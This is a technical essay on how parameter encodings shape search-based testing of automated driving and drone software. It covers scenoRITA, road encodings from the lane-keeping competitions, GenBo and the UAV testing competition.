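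In a search program, the dividing line works as a validity constraint. Without one, a search for collisions would soon concentrate on cars that swerve in two metres ahead, which no software could handle. With a line based on the slower driver, the search would discard every cut-in between 8.7 m and 14.1 m, including those in which the software had time to brake but did not.

### Collisions the list cannot express

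The cut-in at 12 m is harmless only because of what the parameter list holds fixed. Small changes to the frozen variables turn it into a collision:

- The other car brakes at 4 m/s² as soon as it has entered the lane. It stops within 8.7 m, while the automated car needs 29 m to stop and has only 20.7 m. The condition that the other car keeps its speed removes this scenario from the reach.
- The road is so slippery that the automated car can brake at only 3.5 m/s². It then needs a gap of 12.8 m.
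- Dirt on a sensor delays detection by half a second. The car needs 12.9 m, even with full braking at 6 m/s².
- A third car follows 10 m behind the automated car, and its driver copies the braking exactly, but 1.5 s later. The distance between them shrinks by 12.5 m, so the third car hits the automated one from behind.

Hesitation is harder to add. A driver may drift towards the lane, pull back and then move in after all. If the encoding describes the manoeuvre by one sideways speed, no value of that speed reproduces this movement. Software that brakes when the car first drifts over and speeds up when it pulls back could be accelerating when the car returns, and the search would never run that case.

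The general duties in the 2023 version do apply to several of these situations. The system has to avoid a collision if it can do so safely "without causing another one", a condition that matters only in scenarios with a third road user. The definition of the sensors' detection range allows for wear over the vehicle's lifetime. Zhang and colleagues' review gives road friction and sun angle as examples of factors that can affect a driving function. A carmaker can therefore be responsible for a failure that cannot occur in any scenario built from its own parameter list.

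### Where the ranges come from

Neurohr and colleagues distinguish between experts who derive scenario types from laws, system specifications and hazard analysis, and engineers who extract them from recorded traffic. Experts can include situations that no one has recorded, but they overlook combinations. Recordings include such combinations only if they happened where and when someone was measuring, and engineers then have to argue that these places represent the roads the car will drive on.

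Ranges taken from recordings also leave out extreme values. Suppose the testers describe a cut-in by five independent parameters and set each range from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the recorded values. Each range covers 98% of the recorded cut-ins, but only about 90% (0.98⁵) lie within all five. The search cannot try the remaining tenth, which contains the shortest gaps and the largest speed differences.

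A failure can lie just outside such a limit. Suppose cut-ins in the recordings almost never leave a gap of less than 12 m, so the testers start the range there. The software has a flaw that delays its braking by 0.3 s, so at the speeds of the example it needs a gap of 11.2 m instead of 8.7 m. Every run in the range ends without a collision, and the testers conclude that the software handles cut-ins. A gap just under 11.2 m would have exposed the flaw.

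In the worst run, the cars come within 0.8 m of each other, and the gap parameter is exactly at the limit of its range. When the most dangerous scenarios a search finds all lie on the edge of a range, testers have reason to widen it, because worse scenarios may lie outside.

Software can set some ranges itself. Klischat and Althoff, in *Generating Critical Test Scenarios for Automated Vehicles with Evolutionary Algorithms*, start from an existing traffic scene in which every other vehicle already has a path. Three parameters per vehicle change how it moves along that path:

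s(t) = ŝ(t) + p_s + p_v · t + ½ · p_a · t²

Here ŝ(t) is the original position along the lane at time t, p_s shifts the vehicle forwards or backwards, p_v changes its speed, and p_a its acceleration. The search tries to shrink the drivable area, the region the automated car can still reach without a collision.

A vehicle that never comes near the drivable area cannot shrink it, so the program calculates which shifts p_s could bring it there. It uses the most extreme speed and acceleration changes allowed, 3 m/s and 5 m/s². Over the three seconds of a scenario, these can move a vehicle by at most 9 + 22.5 = 31.5 m. If a car would otherwise never come closer than 50 m behind the drivable area, the program can discard all shifts of less than 18.5 m forwards. It then fixes the vehicle with the greatest influence, recalculates the now smaller drivable area, and narrows the ranges of the other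 vehicles. In an intersection scene with three other vehicles and nine parameters, the search took 22 minutes and found a car that ignores the automated car's right of way and forces it to brake hard or swerve.

The method deliberately overestimates the drivable area, so narrowing the position range discards no shift that could matter, given the speed and acceleration ranges and the vehicles already fixed. However, it calculates only the position range. Klischat and Althoff set the speed and acceleration ranges by hand, so the search still cannot produce a car that brakes at 8 m/s² in an originally steady lane. The formula also leaves each car's sideways path unchanged, so the search can make a recorded cut-in happen earlier or closer but cannot make a car cut in if it originally stayed in its lane.

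They also separate fair scenarios from unfair ones without a model driver, by keeping only scenarios in which some collision-free path exists. This test is lenient because the calculation uses the other vehicles' movements over the whole three seconds, so the path may be one that no driver would have chosen without knowing what the others were about to do.

### What practitioners leave out

Song, Engström and Runeson interviewed 13 practitioners from seven companies in Sweden between May and November 2022 for *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023). All were positive about using search to find critical scenarios, but very few described doing so. Test engineers still selected most scenarios by hand.

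Two practitioners from one company, interviewed together, said that searches usually leave out hardware specifications such as sensor quality. An engineer at a car manufacturer said that without a good simulation of the sensors, a search only finds scenarios that are difficult for the software after perception, which plans from a finished list of surrounding objects. The engineer added that fixing those failures might introduce new ones elsewhere in the system.

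A specialist at another manufacturer called for more research on how to select the relevant parameters systematically, and wanted them to cover realistic human behaviour, including malicious behaviour. Each of these opinions comes from a single interview, and the researchers recruited participants partly through their own contacts. The interviews show that some practitioners consider the choice of parameters an unsolved problem, but not how many failures they have missed because of it.

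### Letting the search change every obstacle

*SCENORITA* (Huai, Almanee and colleagues, 2023), from the University of California, Irvine, takes the opposite approach to a short list. It presents a test generator for Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. The generator needs a detailed road map but no starting manoeuvre. It places the automated car and 10 to 30 other road users, which the paper calls obstacles. A genetic algorithm then changes them, keeping the scenarios that score best, mixing their values and making random changes.

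Nine values describe each obstacle: an identification number, start position, end position, length, width, height, speed, type (vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian) and whether it moves. The identification number does not affect the traffic. That leaves eight values per obstacle and 80 to 240 per scenario, not counting the automated car's own route, compared with four rows in the cut-in table above.

If a mixing step gives a pedestrian the speed of a car, the program draws a new speed from the range for pedestrians, 4.5 to 10.5 km/h. If no legal route connects an obstacle's start and end, the program corrects those points. These validity constraints replace the manual set-up used in other tools, and they ensure that most scenarios in this very large space can run.

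Huai and colleagues call the obstacles "fully mutable", but the term covers only these nine values. Each obstacle drives the shortest route along the lanes, so it cannot hesitate or abandon a manoeuvre, and it doesn't react to the automated car. The simulator gives Apollo the exact position of every obstacle and moves the car precisely along the planned path. As with the cut-in list, the search therefore cannot include a degraded sensor or a wet road. *LawBreaker* (2022), an earlier tool, lets the search change the weather and nearly everything about other vehicles, but it never mixes the positions of two scenarios, to avoid creating infeasible ones. In *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the search changes starting positions, the number of vehicles and the timing of traffic lights.

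Scenarios in the 2023 study lasted 30 seconds, and each run of the search lasted 12 hours. Five runs on each of four Californian maps produced 1,146 unique violations of Apollo's driving rules, after a clustering program had merged similar ones:

| Violation | Unique cases |
|---|---|
| Unsafe lane change (more than 5 s on a lane boundary) | 565 |
| Hard braking | 240 |
| Speeding | 208 |
| Fast acceleration | 71 |
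| Collision | 62 |

Most of these are not dangerous in themselves. In one collision found with the wide encoding, Apollo was approaching a car driving slowly in its own lane, 7 m ahead. Apollo's prediction module predicted that the car would leave the road to the left, so Apollo kept going at 30 km/h and hit it. Huai and colleagues write that Apollo would have had to brake at 4.92 m/s², but that is the braking needed to stop within 7 m. The other car was moving at 3.3 m/s, and slowing to that speed would have taken only about 1.8 m/s², so the collision was easily preventable.

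### How much of the gain belongs to the encoding

Huai and colleagues compared scenoRITA with two earlier tools. AV-Fuzzer varies two vehicles around an automated car that drives along a single lane, and AutoFuzz starts from a manually specified junction scenario. On the San Francisco map, scenoRITA's scenarios passed through all 91 junctions and 177 of 201 traffic signals, while AV-Fuzzer's passed through none.

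This difference does come from what each encoding keeps fixed. By varying the car's route, scenoRITA also found places where Apollo stops and never moves again. The cause was an error in the map, and Apollo's developers accepted the researchers' correction. A tool that always uses the same stretch of road could have found such an error only on that stretch.

The violation counts are harder to attribute. The last column here divides all violations, including repeats, by the number of scenarios, using the hourly rates in the paper to estimate how many scenarios scenoRITA ran on each map:

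| Map and tool | Scenarios | Unique violations | All violations | Per 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, scenoRITA | About 24,450 | 431 | 2,293 | 9.4 |
| San Francisco, AV-Fuzzer | 2,651 | 7 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Borregas Avenue, scenoRITA | About 27,450 | 305 | 1,458 | 5.3 |
| Borregas Avenue, AutoFuzz | 500 | 37 | 90 | 18 |

On Borregas Avenue, AutoFuzz produced more than three times as many violations per scenario as scenoRITA, nearly all of them unsafe lane changes. It found fewer violations in total because it ran so few scenarios. Technical problems limited its runs to about an hour, compared with 12 hours for scenoRITA. AutoFuzz and AV-Fuzzer also depended on a slower external simulator, while scenoRITA used Apollo's lightweight built-in simulation and ran scenarios in parallel.

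The rule for counting collisions also favours scenoRITA. It excludes a collision if the obstacle was on a lane boundary or hit the automated car from behind, on the grounds that Apollo is not to blame. In one 12-hour run, AV-Fuzzer produced 190 collisions. Huai and colleagues attribute 69 to obstacles hitting the car from behind and 121 to reckless lane changes by the obstacle, so none counted.

Those 121 are cut-ins or close variants, and the rule discards them without calculating whether Apollo could have braked. In the 12 m example, the cars would touch after 1.44 s if the software did not brake at all. The other car, 1.8 m wide and drifting sideways at 1 m/s, would still be on the lane boundary, so the rule would not count the collision, even though the software would have failed under the UN regulation.

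*scenoRITA* (2021), an earlier version of the study, better isolates the effect of the encoding. It compares two versions of the tool that use the same simulator, maps and scoring and differ only in how they generate scenarios. The fully mutable version can mix the attributes of individual obstacles, while the other, like older tools, can only move whole obstacles from one scenario to another. The fully mutable version found just under a quarter more unique violations. The comparison with AV-Fuzzer, where the ratio is about 60 to 1, suggests a much larger gain.

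Even the smaller figure needs careful reading, because the preprint used an older version of Apollo and counted every contact as a collision, including those in which the other vehicle was at fault. Both versions of the search could also place obstacles anywhere on the map, so they could probably reach a similar range of scenarios. In that case, the gain would measure how easily the search moves through the space, which also depends on the encoding, rather than the benefit of reaching more scenarios.

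The wide space also seems to make the search less reliable on large maps. On the small Borregas Avenue map, each run found 5.4 unique collisions on average. On the San Francisco map, one run found ten and the other four found one each. Huai and colleagues think that on large maps the obstacles often travel far from the automated car and need many generations to come near it. Klischat and Althoff's calculation of useful positions addresses this problem, and nothing in scenoRITA's design seems to rule out something similar.

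### The case for a fixed list

Approval authorities have reasons to keep the short list. An adaptive search looks for more scenarios like those that the software under test handles badly, so two cars tested this way meet different scenarios, and the number of failures doesn't show which one is safer. With a fixed list, both cars face the same cut-ins. An inspector can also read four ranges and object to one of them, which is hardly possible with 240 values per scenario. The European Commission states in its rules for fully automated vehicles that their assessment relies heavily on the traffic scenarios relevant to each use, so these need to be defined. Two of the practitioners Song and colleagues interviewed wanted a catalogue of scenarios for testing every new software release.

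Testers can also assign probabilities to a short list of parameters. Suppose recordings show that one cut-in in 10,000 falls into the region where the software fails, and that a car meets a cut-in every 50 km. The testers can then expect one failure per 500,000 km and compare that with human drivers. They can't make such an estimate for scenoRITA's 1,146 violations, because nobody knows how often traffic produces a particular arrangement of 20 road users. Several interviewed practitioners complained that searches find scenarios too unlikely to matter, and suggested building the probability into the search.

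If the parameter list assumes dry roads, clean sensors and drivers who keep a constant speed after cutting in, the estimate of one failure per 500,000 km applies only under those conditions. Neurohr and colleagues add that sampling by real-world frequency assumes that how often a scenario occurs indicates how much it matters for safety, but rare combinations can be the critical ones.

Testers can use a wide search to find what a list of scenarios is missing. If scenoRITA, or a tool that also varies the weather, finds a collision that no entry can express, engineers can add the missing parameter, collect data on how often its values occur, and test every later release with the extended entry. The practitioners who asked for a catalogue also said that it has to keep evolving.

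## The same road drawn with different coordinates

The comparison between scenoRITA and AV-Fuzzer mixes the effect of the encoding with the effects of different simulators, traffic and rules for counting failures. Lane-keeping tests are simpler because one car drives alone and only the shape of the road changes from run to run. A run fails if too much of the car leaves its lane.

A workshop on search-based software testing held competitions for this task in 2021, 2022 and 2023. Entrants submit programs that generate roads for testing in the BeamNG driving simulator. The simulator takes a list of points in the plane and draws a smooth road through them. A checker rejects any road that crosses itself, bends too sharply or leaves a map of 200 by 200 units. The weather and light are the same in every run. All entrants therefore produce the same kind of scenario, but their programs can search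 different sets of numbers to produce it.

### Points, splines and Bezier curves

The most direct encoding is the simulator's own input, a list of coordinates, so a road through six points is a vector of twelve numbers. Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres (2022), in *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for Online Test Generation for Cyber Physical Systems*, drew 5,000 such vectors at random and estimated that a random vector has a 0.36% chance of giving a valid road. Two random points on the map are about 104 units apart on average, so a road through six of them runs back and forth for roughly 520 units and nearly always crosses itself or turns too sharply to be valid.

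*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) uses the points as control points of Catmull-Rom splines, which are smooth curves made of short pieces. Each piece connects two neighbouring control points, and its shape also depends on the point before and the point after them, so moving one control point changes at most four pieces. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) shows a road that passes through only seven of its nine control points, because the outermost two just shape the ends.

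Riccio and Tonella's validity rules require different start and end points, a road inside a square map and no self-crossing, so their search can produce roads with very sharp bends. It looks for pairs of similar roads on either side of a performance boundary. For a well-trained lane-keeping network, nearly all the roads at the boundary violated American guidelines for highway design. For a poorly trained one, many were roads that could exist. Searching beyond realistic roads was useful here because it showed how far the better network could be pushed before it failed.

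Bezier curves also use control points, but the road passes through only the first and last of them. Each position in between is a weighted average of all the control points. With seven control points, moving the middle one 10 units sideways shifts the middle of the road by 3.1 units and a position a quarter of the way along the curve by 1.3. Klück, Klampfl and Wotawa (2021) call this "global influence" in *Automatic Generation of Challenging Road Networks for ALKS Testing*. Because of it, a search that tries to sharpen one bend also alters all the others.

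In each of four runs, their genetic algorithm tested between 336 and 374 roads, of which between 13 and 47 failed. Most of the failing roads within a run were nearly identical. When the algorithm restarted from random roads after each failure, it found only one to three failing roads per run. The near-copies probably come more from the algorithm than from Bezier curves, since a genetic algorithm that finds a failing road goes on to produce variations of it.

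### Angles and curvatures

An encoding can also describe a road by its segments. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, give the example

(−90, −110, 173, −120, −140, 10, 20, 18, 17, 15)

The first five numbers are the directions of five segments, measured in degrees from the horizontal, and the last five are their lengths. The search changes a direction by up to 8 degrees at a time. An 8-degree change to a segment 20 units long moves the rest of the road about 2.8 units without turning it.

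Recording each segment's direction as an angle puts 179 and −179 degrees at opposite ends of the range, although they are almost the same direction. In the example, the second and third segments differ by 283 as numbers but by only 77 degrees on the map. Sorokin and colleagues encourage variety by rewarding vectors that are far from those already tested, so two almost identical roads can count as very different. Numbering the cells of a grid row by row causes the same problem, because neighboring cells in different rows can get distant numbers.

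Frenetic, one of the most successful tools in the 2021 competition, describes a road by its curvature. Curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the bend, with a plus or minus sign for its direction, so a straight road has curvature 0. The program starts at a given point with a given heading and builds the road step by step. In its simplest form, with step length s, heading θ and curvature κ, each step is

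θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ + κᵢ · s

xᵢ = xᵢ₋₁ + s · cos θᵢ,  yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + s · sin θᵢ

Peltomäki and colleagues describe a road by five curvatures between −0.07 and 0.07, with a step of 15 units. A curvature of 0.02 turns the road 17 degrees within one step, and −0.05 turns it 43 degrees the other way. From a sample of 5,000 random vectors, they estimated that such a vector gives a valid road with probability 0.48, about 130 times the probability for random points.

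If the first curvature changes by 0.01, all five steps turn by 8.6 degrees, and the far end of a straight road moves about 11 units. That is a large change on the map, but the later bends keep their shape, so the car steers through them as before. Moving a raw point has nearly the opposite effect. If points lie 15 units apart on a straight road, shifting one 5 units sideways leaves the far end in place but bends the road by 37 degrees at that point.

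### The price of more valid roads

Five steps of 15 units make a road 75 units long. The maximum curvature of 0.07 corresponds to a radius of about 14 units, so no bend can be tighter than that. Every road starts at the middle of the map's bottom edge and heads straight up.

The raw encoding can also represent all of these roads, since each is a list of six points. But random points would hardly ever produce one, because the chance that five points in a row each land within 15 units of the previous one is about 1 in 580 million. The two encodings therefore sample very different roads, and the difference between 0.0036 and 0.48 reflects the length of the roads as well as the choice of coordinates.

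Short roads pass the checker more easily. A road of 75 units that starts at the middle of the bottom edge cannot reach any of the other three edges. It also cannot cross itself, because closing a circle with a radius of 14 units takes about 90 units of road. The half that the checker rejects must therefore either curl back below the bottom edge or break the rule on sharp bends. Measuring the benefit of curvature alone would require a comparison with raw points placed equally close together.

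The short road excludes some failures because the car cannot pick up speed on a 200-unit straight and then meet a bend, or drive through a long series of bends in which small steering errors add up. Peltomäki and colleagues call the choice of six points arbitrary and explain that neural networks are hard to train on a small amount of high-dimensional data. The search program's training requirements thus limited the scenarios it could find.

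Fixing the start and heading probably excludes fewer failures. Peltomäki and colleagues argue that the score should stay the same if the whole road is moved or rotated. That is plausible for BeamNG's built-in driver on a flat, uniform map. For software that steers by camera under a low sun, the heading could matter, and a search using this encoding would miss the difference.

Encoding roads as curvatures also doesn't guarantee that similar vectors get similar scores. Peltomäki and colleagues show two roads that look almost the same, but 26% of the car's body left the lane on one and 99% on the other.

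### Search steps that depend on the coordinates

A genetic algorithm combines two roads by cutting both vectors at the same place and swapping the ends, a step called crossover. Its effect on the road depends on the encoding. If the vectors list curvatures, the new road begins with the bends of one parent and continues smoothly into those of the other. If they list directions and lengths, the second part keeps its compass direction, so the join can be a sharp corner. If they list raw points, the road jumps from a point in one parent to a point in the other, which may be on the far side of the map.

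*Frenetic* and its rivals therefore differ in more than how they encode a road. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026), a study of surgical-robot software, comes closer to a controlled comparison by running the same three search methods in three different encodings. However, the paper notes that changing the encoding also changes the geometric effect of mutation and crossover. This means that even this design cannot fully separate the effects of the encoding from those of the search method.

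Some of Frenetic's changes to a road are easy only when the road is encoded as curvatures. When a road makes the car fail, the program creates variations by reversing the list of curvatures, swapping its halves, or mirroring the road by changing the sign of every curvature. In Peltomäki and colleagues' setup, the mirror image of a road that fits on the map also fits, because the start lies in the middle of the bottom edge.

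### What the competitions show

*Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding* (Blattner, Kehrer and colleagues, 2024) reports that about half of Frenetic's roads were valid and that it found 20 to 25 failing roads on average in the 2021 competition. These results show that a curvature encoding can do well, but they don't show how Frenetic would have done with Bezier curves or raw points.

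Peltomäki and colleagues built WOGAN as their entry for the 2022 competition. It starts with 60 random roads and trains one neural network to generate curvature vectors similar to those that scored high. Another network predicts the score of each new road, so WOGAN simulates only promising ones. They compared it with random search and an updated version of Frenetic, giving each tool two hours and repeating the experiment 20 times. A road counted as failing if more than 95% of the car left the lane.

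| Average per two-hour run | Random search | WOGAN | Frenetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points per road | 6 | 6 | 15 to 25 at the start, then variable |
| Roads simulated | 338 | 254 | 201 |
| Failing roads | 8.7 | 31.3 | 21.5 |
| Share that failed | 2.6% | 12.3% | 10.7% |
| Diversity of failing roads | 16.4 | 11.5 | 16.9 |

Random search and WOGAN use the same five curvatures, so WOGAN's 3.6-fold lead in failing roads comes from the search algorithm. The comparison with Frenetic is less clear because Frenetic's roads are longer, so it simulates fewer of them, but the car has more places to fail on each one. Peltomäki and colleagues point out that the diversity figures are also hard to compare, because roads with more points naturally vary more. They warn too that their version of Frenetic is not equivalent to the original.

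Blattner and colleagues' own tool, Frenilla, which also encodes roads as curvatures, achieved a much larger gain. In two hours of simulation, about 509 of its roughly 800 roads failed, compared with 20 to 25 of Frenetic's. None of Frenilla's roads crossed itself. However, Frenilla counted a run as a failure once 30% of the car was outside the lane. Its roads took about nine seconds each, while Frenetic needed about 36 seconds per road in Peltomäki and colleagues' experiment. Frenilla had also learned from 12,561 road segments simulated earlier. Blattner and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison needs identical conditions. The more than 20-fold difference cannot be attributed to the encoding, which is much the same in both tools.

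All the competition counts also depend on a single simulator. Sorokin and colleagues tested three lane-keeping networks on roads found with one simulator, then reran some of the failing roads five times in each of two others. On average, only 47% failed every time. One 70 m road made the car leave its lane in the BeamNG and Donkey simulators but not in Udacity. A tool can therefore find more failing roads by exploiting a quirk of the simulator, and an encoding that makes such roads easy to reach will look better than it is.

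### Letting a network choose the coordinates

The encodings described so far were designed by hand. Humeniuk and Khomh (2025), in *Representation Improvement in Latent Space for Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, train a neural network to produce one. They start from a list of 17 curvatures and search in a latent space, a compact set of coordinates that the network has learned.

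They first collect 10,000 roads by running a genetic algorithm 50 times and keeping the last 200 roads of each run. The algorithm gives a road a higher score the sharper its sharpest bend is, up to a limit, so it doesn't need to simulate the car. With their settings, it scores about 260,000 roads. Simulating that many would take three to six months, since their simulator needs half a minute to a minute per road.

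They then train a variational autoencoder on these roads. It has an encoder, which turns a road x into a latent vector z, and a decoder, which turns z back into a road. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high if the decoder can reconstruct the original road from its latent vector. The KL term measures how much the encoder's distribution q of latent vectors differs from p, a standard normal distribution. Subtracting it discourages the network from scattering roads across isolated parts of the latent space. Neighbouring latent vectors should therefore decode to similar roads, which an adaptive sampler needs.

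Finally, a genetic algorithm searches the latent vectors, the decoder turns each into 17 curvatures, and the simulator runs the road. Humeniuk and Khomh report finding 3 to 4.6 times as many failures as the baseline methods. In their introduction, they instead report 3 to 4.5 times as many diverse failing scenarios as searches in the original space. Both ranges combine the road tests with tests of a drone that flies past obstacles, so neither gives the gain for roads alone.

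The original space for roads is already a list of curvatures, so the latent space was compared with a good encoding rather than with raw points. This comparison also comes closer than the competitions to isolating the effect of the encoding. But the latent space has an advantage besides smoothness. The autoencoder was trained on roads chosen for their sharp bends, so even random latent vectors at the start of a search tend to decode to roads with sharp bends. Measuring how much the coordinates themselves add would require a comparison with a curvature search that starts from the same 10,000 roads.

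The search also reaches fewer roads, because it can run only those the decoder can produce, and these depend on the training roads. If the latent vector has fewer than 17 entries, the decoder's roads form a thin surface within the 17-dimensional space of curvature lists. A car that drifts out of its lane on a long, gentle bend could be hard to find, because few such roads would have been selected for training. Generators trained on traffic data are similarly limited by what someone recorded.

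### One road, many ways to enter it

In all these tests the car starts in a standard position. Biagiola and colleagues, for instance, place it in the centre of the right lane, pointing along the road. If the car drives safely, the road counts as a pass and the search moves on.

*Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) presents GenBo, a tool that instead keeps the road fixed and varies a vector of four numbers: the car's two position coordinates, its speed and its orientation. A validity constraint keeps the centre of the car within 2 m of the middle of the lane, its speed at or below 30 km/h and its orientation within 20 degrees of the road's direction.

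GenBo begins with two similar starting states from which the car stays in its lane for 12.5 seconds. It repeatedly changes both, moving the car further from the middle of the lane, increasing its speed or turning it further off course, until the car fails. It then uses binary search to find the step at which the car succeeds from one state and fails from the other. The two states may differ by at most 0.4 m in position, 3 km/h in speed and 7.2 degrees in heading.

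Biagiola and Tonella tested Dave-2, a neural network that steers from camera images, on the closed track where they had trained it. All four versions they used could drive two laps without leaving the lane. GenBo still found an average of 10.7 boundary pairs per run for the least trained version and 5.9 for the best. In one pair, the best version kept the car in its lane at about 24 km/h but left the lane at about 27 km/h from the same position and orientation. A simpler search over the same four numbers found only 5.2 and 0.8 pairs, respectively, so the result again depends on the algorithm as well as the encoding.

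Most of these failures are avoidable, since an autopilot that knows the exact shape of the track recovered from 89% to 100% of the failing states, depending on the network. The failing states may still be unfair tests, because the car might not get into some of them by itself. Biagiola and Tonella write that the validity limits ensure that the car can get into every valid state, but the limits check position, speed and orientation separately. In their setup the car slows down as it steers more sharply, so it might never reach a bend at 30 km/h. A road search avoids this problem, because the software drives the car into each bend. But GenBo's states are realistic for a car that takes over after a human driver has swerved, and a road search that always starts from the centre of the lane would miss them.

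Retraining on failures found on one road also improved driving on others. Biagiola and Tonella had the autopilot drive from the failing states and added its steering to the training data. On eight other tracks, the average success rate of the best network rose from 18.75% to 32.5%, and that of the second best from 8.75% to 32.8%. Both retrained networks still failed every time on two of those tracks.

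One of the eight tracks was the mirror image of the training track. The best network completed every run on the original and failed every run on the mirrored version. The curvatures of the two tracks differ only in sign. Frenetic's mirrored roads may therefore be little more than repeats for a driver with perfect knowledge of the road, but they can be new tests for a network that has mostly learned to turn one way.

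## A drone among movable boxes

The workshop that ran the road competitions added one for drones in 2024. Entrants in the UAV (unmanned aerial vehicle) Testing Competition write programs that place boxes in the path of a simulated drone, trying to make it crash or fly too close to them. The programs can change only the boxes.

The system under test is PX4-Avoidance, an add-on to the open-source autopilot PX4. The autopilot plans a path to the next waypoint, and PX4-Avoidance replaces any points on that path that would bring the drone too close to an obstacle. The drone has to turn to see what is beside it because it detects obstacles with a single forward-facing stereo camera (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2025, *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*).

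### What an entrant may change

In *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues, 2024), the organisers describe each box by seven values:

| Value | Rule |
|---|---|
| Position east and north | The whole box must lie inside a rectangle of 70 by 40 m |
| Position above the ground | Always 0 |
| Length and width | Free, but boxes must not overlap |
| Height | More than 10 m, the drone's flight height |
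| Rotation | Free |

The drone may not fly over a box, so the box's exact height should make no difference. That leaves five values per box. The rules allowed up to four boxes in 2024, for at most 20 parameters, and up to three in 2025, for at most 15. A valid layout must also leave the drone a way through, which rules out a long wall across its path.

Everything else is fixed. The firmware, drone model and mission are predefined, according to *Competition Overview*, the call for the 2026 edition from ICST, a software testing conference that now shares the competition with the workshop. In the three missions common to all editions, 45% to 57% of the planned path lies outside the rectangle where boxes can be placed.

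Each program could simulate 200 layouts per mission in 2024 and 100 in later years. The organisers then rerun up to 20 of the layouts it submits, several times each, and give points for the closest distance between drone and box:

| Closest distance | Points |
|---|---|
| Under 0.25 m | 5 |
| 0.25 m to under 1 m | 2 |
| 1 m to under 1.5 m | 1 |
| 1.5 m or more | 0 |

If p is the average number of points, n the number of boxes and t the average flight time in minutes, the layout scores

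10 · p / (n² · t)

A layout that makes the drone crash in every run of a four-minute flight scores 3.1 with two boxes, 1.4 with three and 0.8 with four. The rules allow three or four boxes, but the formula discourages using them. The 2024 winner still used three. In 2025 three of the five entrants used only two boxes, and the other two used two or three.

Programs also earn credit for variety, and the organisers have changed how they measure it. In 2024 they penalised layouts that led to nearly identical flights. In 2025 they compared the ground that the boxes covered, so two layouts counted as different if their boxes did not overlap. A program could therefore move both boxes ten metres further along a straight stretch and get full credit for a new test, even if the drone flew the same curve ten metres further on. Under the 2026 rules, the organisers measure the variety of the boxes and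 of the flight paths separately.

### Two boxes and an S-shaped path

The winning program of 2025 hardly searches the 15-parameter space. Shrinah and Eder (2025), in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator*, build every layout from two boxes, using what they know about how PX4-Avoidance chooses its way:

1. Choose a straight leg of the mission that crosses the rectangle near its middle.
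2. Put a box 2 m wide across the leg at an angle, so that one third of its length lies on one side and two thirds on the other. The planner prefers headings close to the direction of the goal, so the drone goes round the shorter part.
3. Put a second box at right angles to the first and close to it, also 2 m wide but 1.75 times as long. After passing the first box, the drone turns back towards the goal. The second box keeps it from swinging wide, so it has to make the turn near the first box.

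The drone flies an S-shaped path with little room in the second bend. If the first box is 12 m long, the leg crosses it 4 m from one end, and the second box is 21 m long.

Two boxes normally have ten free values. The construction fixes both widths, the angle and length of the second box, and the sideways position of the first. At most five values remain free: the first box's length, angle and position along the leg, and the second box's two coordinates, which can vary only within a small area.

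A search over all ten values would rarely find this arrangement by chance. A second box placed at random has a 1 in 9 chance of standing within 10 degrees of a right angle to the first. Its centre has a 1 in 28 chance of landing in a particular 10 by 10 m patch. Both happen about once in 250 attempts, even if the first box is already in a good place.

The generator also saves simulator time by first testing each layout in a simplified simulator, which runs the drone's real path planner but replaces the flight physics with a few rules, such as a top speed of 3 m/s. Only layouts with a predicted distance under 1.5 m go to the full simulator. In the talk *Model-Based UAV Test Case Generation*, Shrinah and Bennett (2025) said that 1,000 evaluations take about 100 hours in the full simulator and 1.5 hours in the simplified one. That makes the simplified simulator about 67 times faster, though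 the article claims a speedup of only one order of magnitude.

The generator submitted only layouts that had brought the drone within 1.5 m of a box in the full simulator. When the organisers reran up to 20 per mission, only 24 of 57 did so again on average, partly because PX4's flights vary from run to run. The 2025 study by Khatiri and colleagues shows four layouts that differ only slightly in the position of the right-hand box. The drone flew two of them safely, came too close in the third and crashed in the fourth.

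### What the construction cannot build

The second box always stands at right angles to the first, so the generator never makes a corridor between two parallel walls. Since both boxes are 2 m wide, the drone never has to round the corner of a building-sized block without seeing what is behind it. A third box could create a dead end, which the drone might notice only after flying in, because its camera faces forwards. The generator's construction rules out all of these layouts, although the competition's encoding can express them. The generator also places both boxes for a single leg, so it does not look for failures at the turns between legs.

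The construction also depends on the current planner. If PX4's developers changed the planner so that the drone went round the longer part of the first box, the second box would be on the wrong side. The generator would then find fewer failures, even if the new planner were no safer. A search over all ten values could adapt to the new behaviour, but it would need many more runs.

### One run for many layouts

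A box 15 m along a leg and 3 m to its left poses much the same problem whether the leg runs north or east. Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, use this to reuse simulation results from one mission in others. Their reference mission is a single straight leg through the middle of the rectangle. For a new mission, they choose the leg with the most usable space around it, then shift and rotate the map until that leg lies on the reference leg. A box with centre c and rotation r becomes

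c′ = p₀ + R(−φ)(c − p),  r′ = r − φ

Here p is a point on the new leg, p₀ is the matching point on the reference leg, φ is the angle between the two legs, and R(−φ) rotates back by that angle. The length and width stay the same. Many parameter vectors from different missions therefore map to one vector in the reference mission, and running that vector gives information about all of them.

They simulated 2,716 random two-box layouts on the reference mission and trained a small neural network to predict the drone's closest distance to the boxes, using the ten values that describe each layout. The program then generates many layouts for the new mission, keeps those with a short predicted distance, and swaps some of them for others that make the set more varied. Only the final set goes to the full simulator.

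| Mission | Legs crossing the box area | Typical prediction error | Layouts under 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference mission, random layouts | 1 | 0.50 m | 10% |
| CS4 | 1 | 0.71 m | 49% |
| CS2 | 2 | 1.35 m | 34% |
| CS5 | 3 | 1.46 m | 42% |

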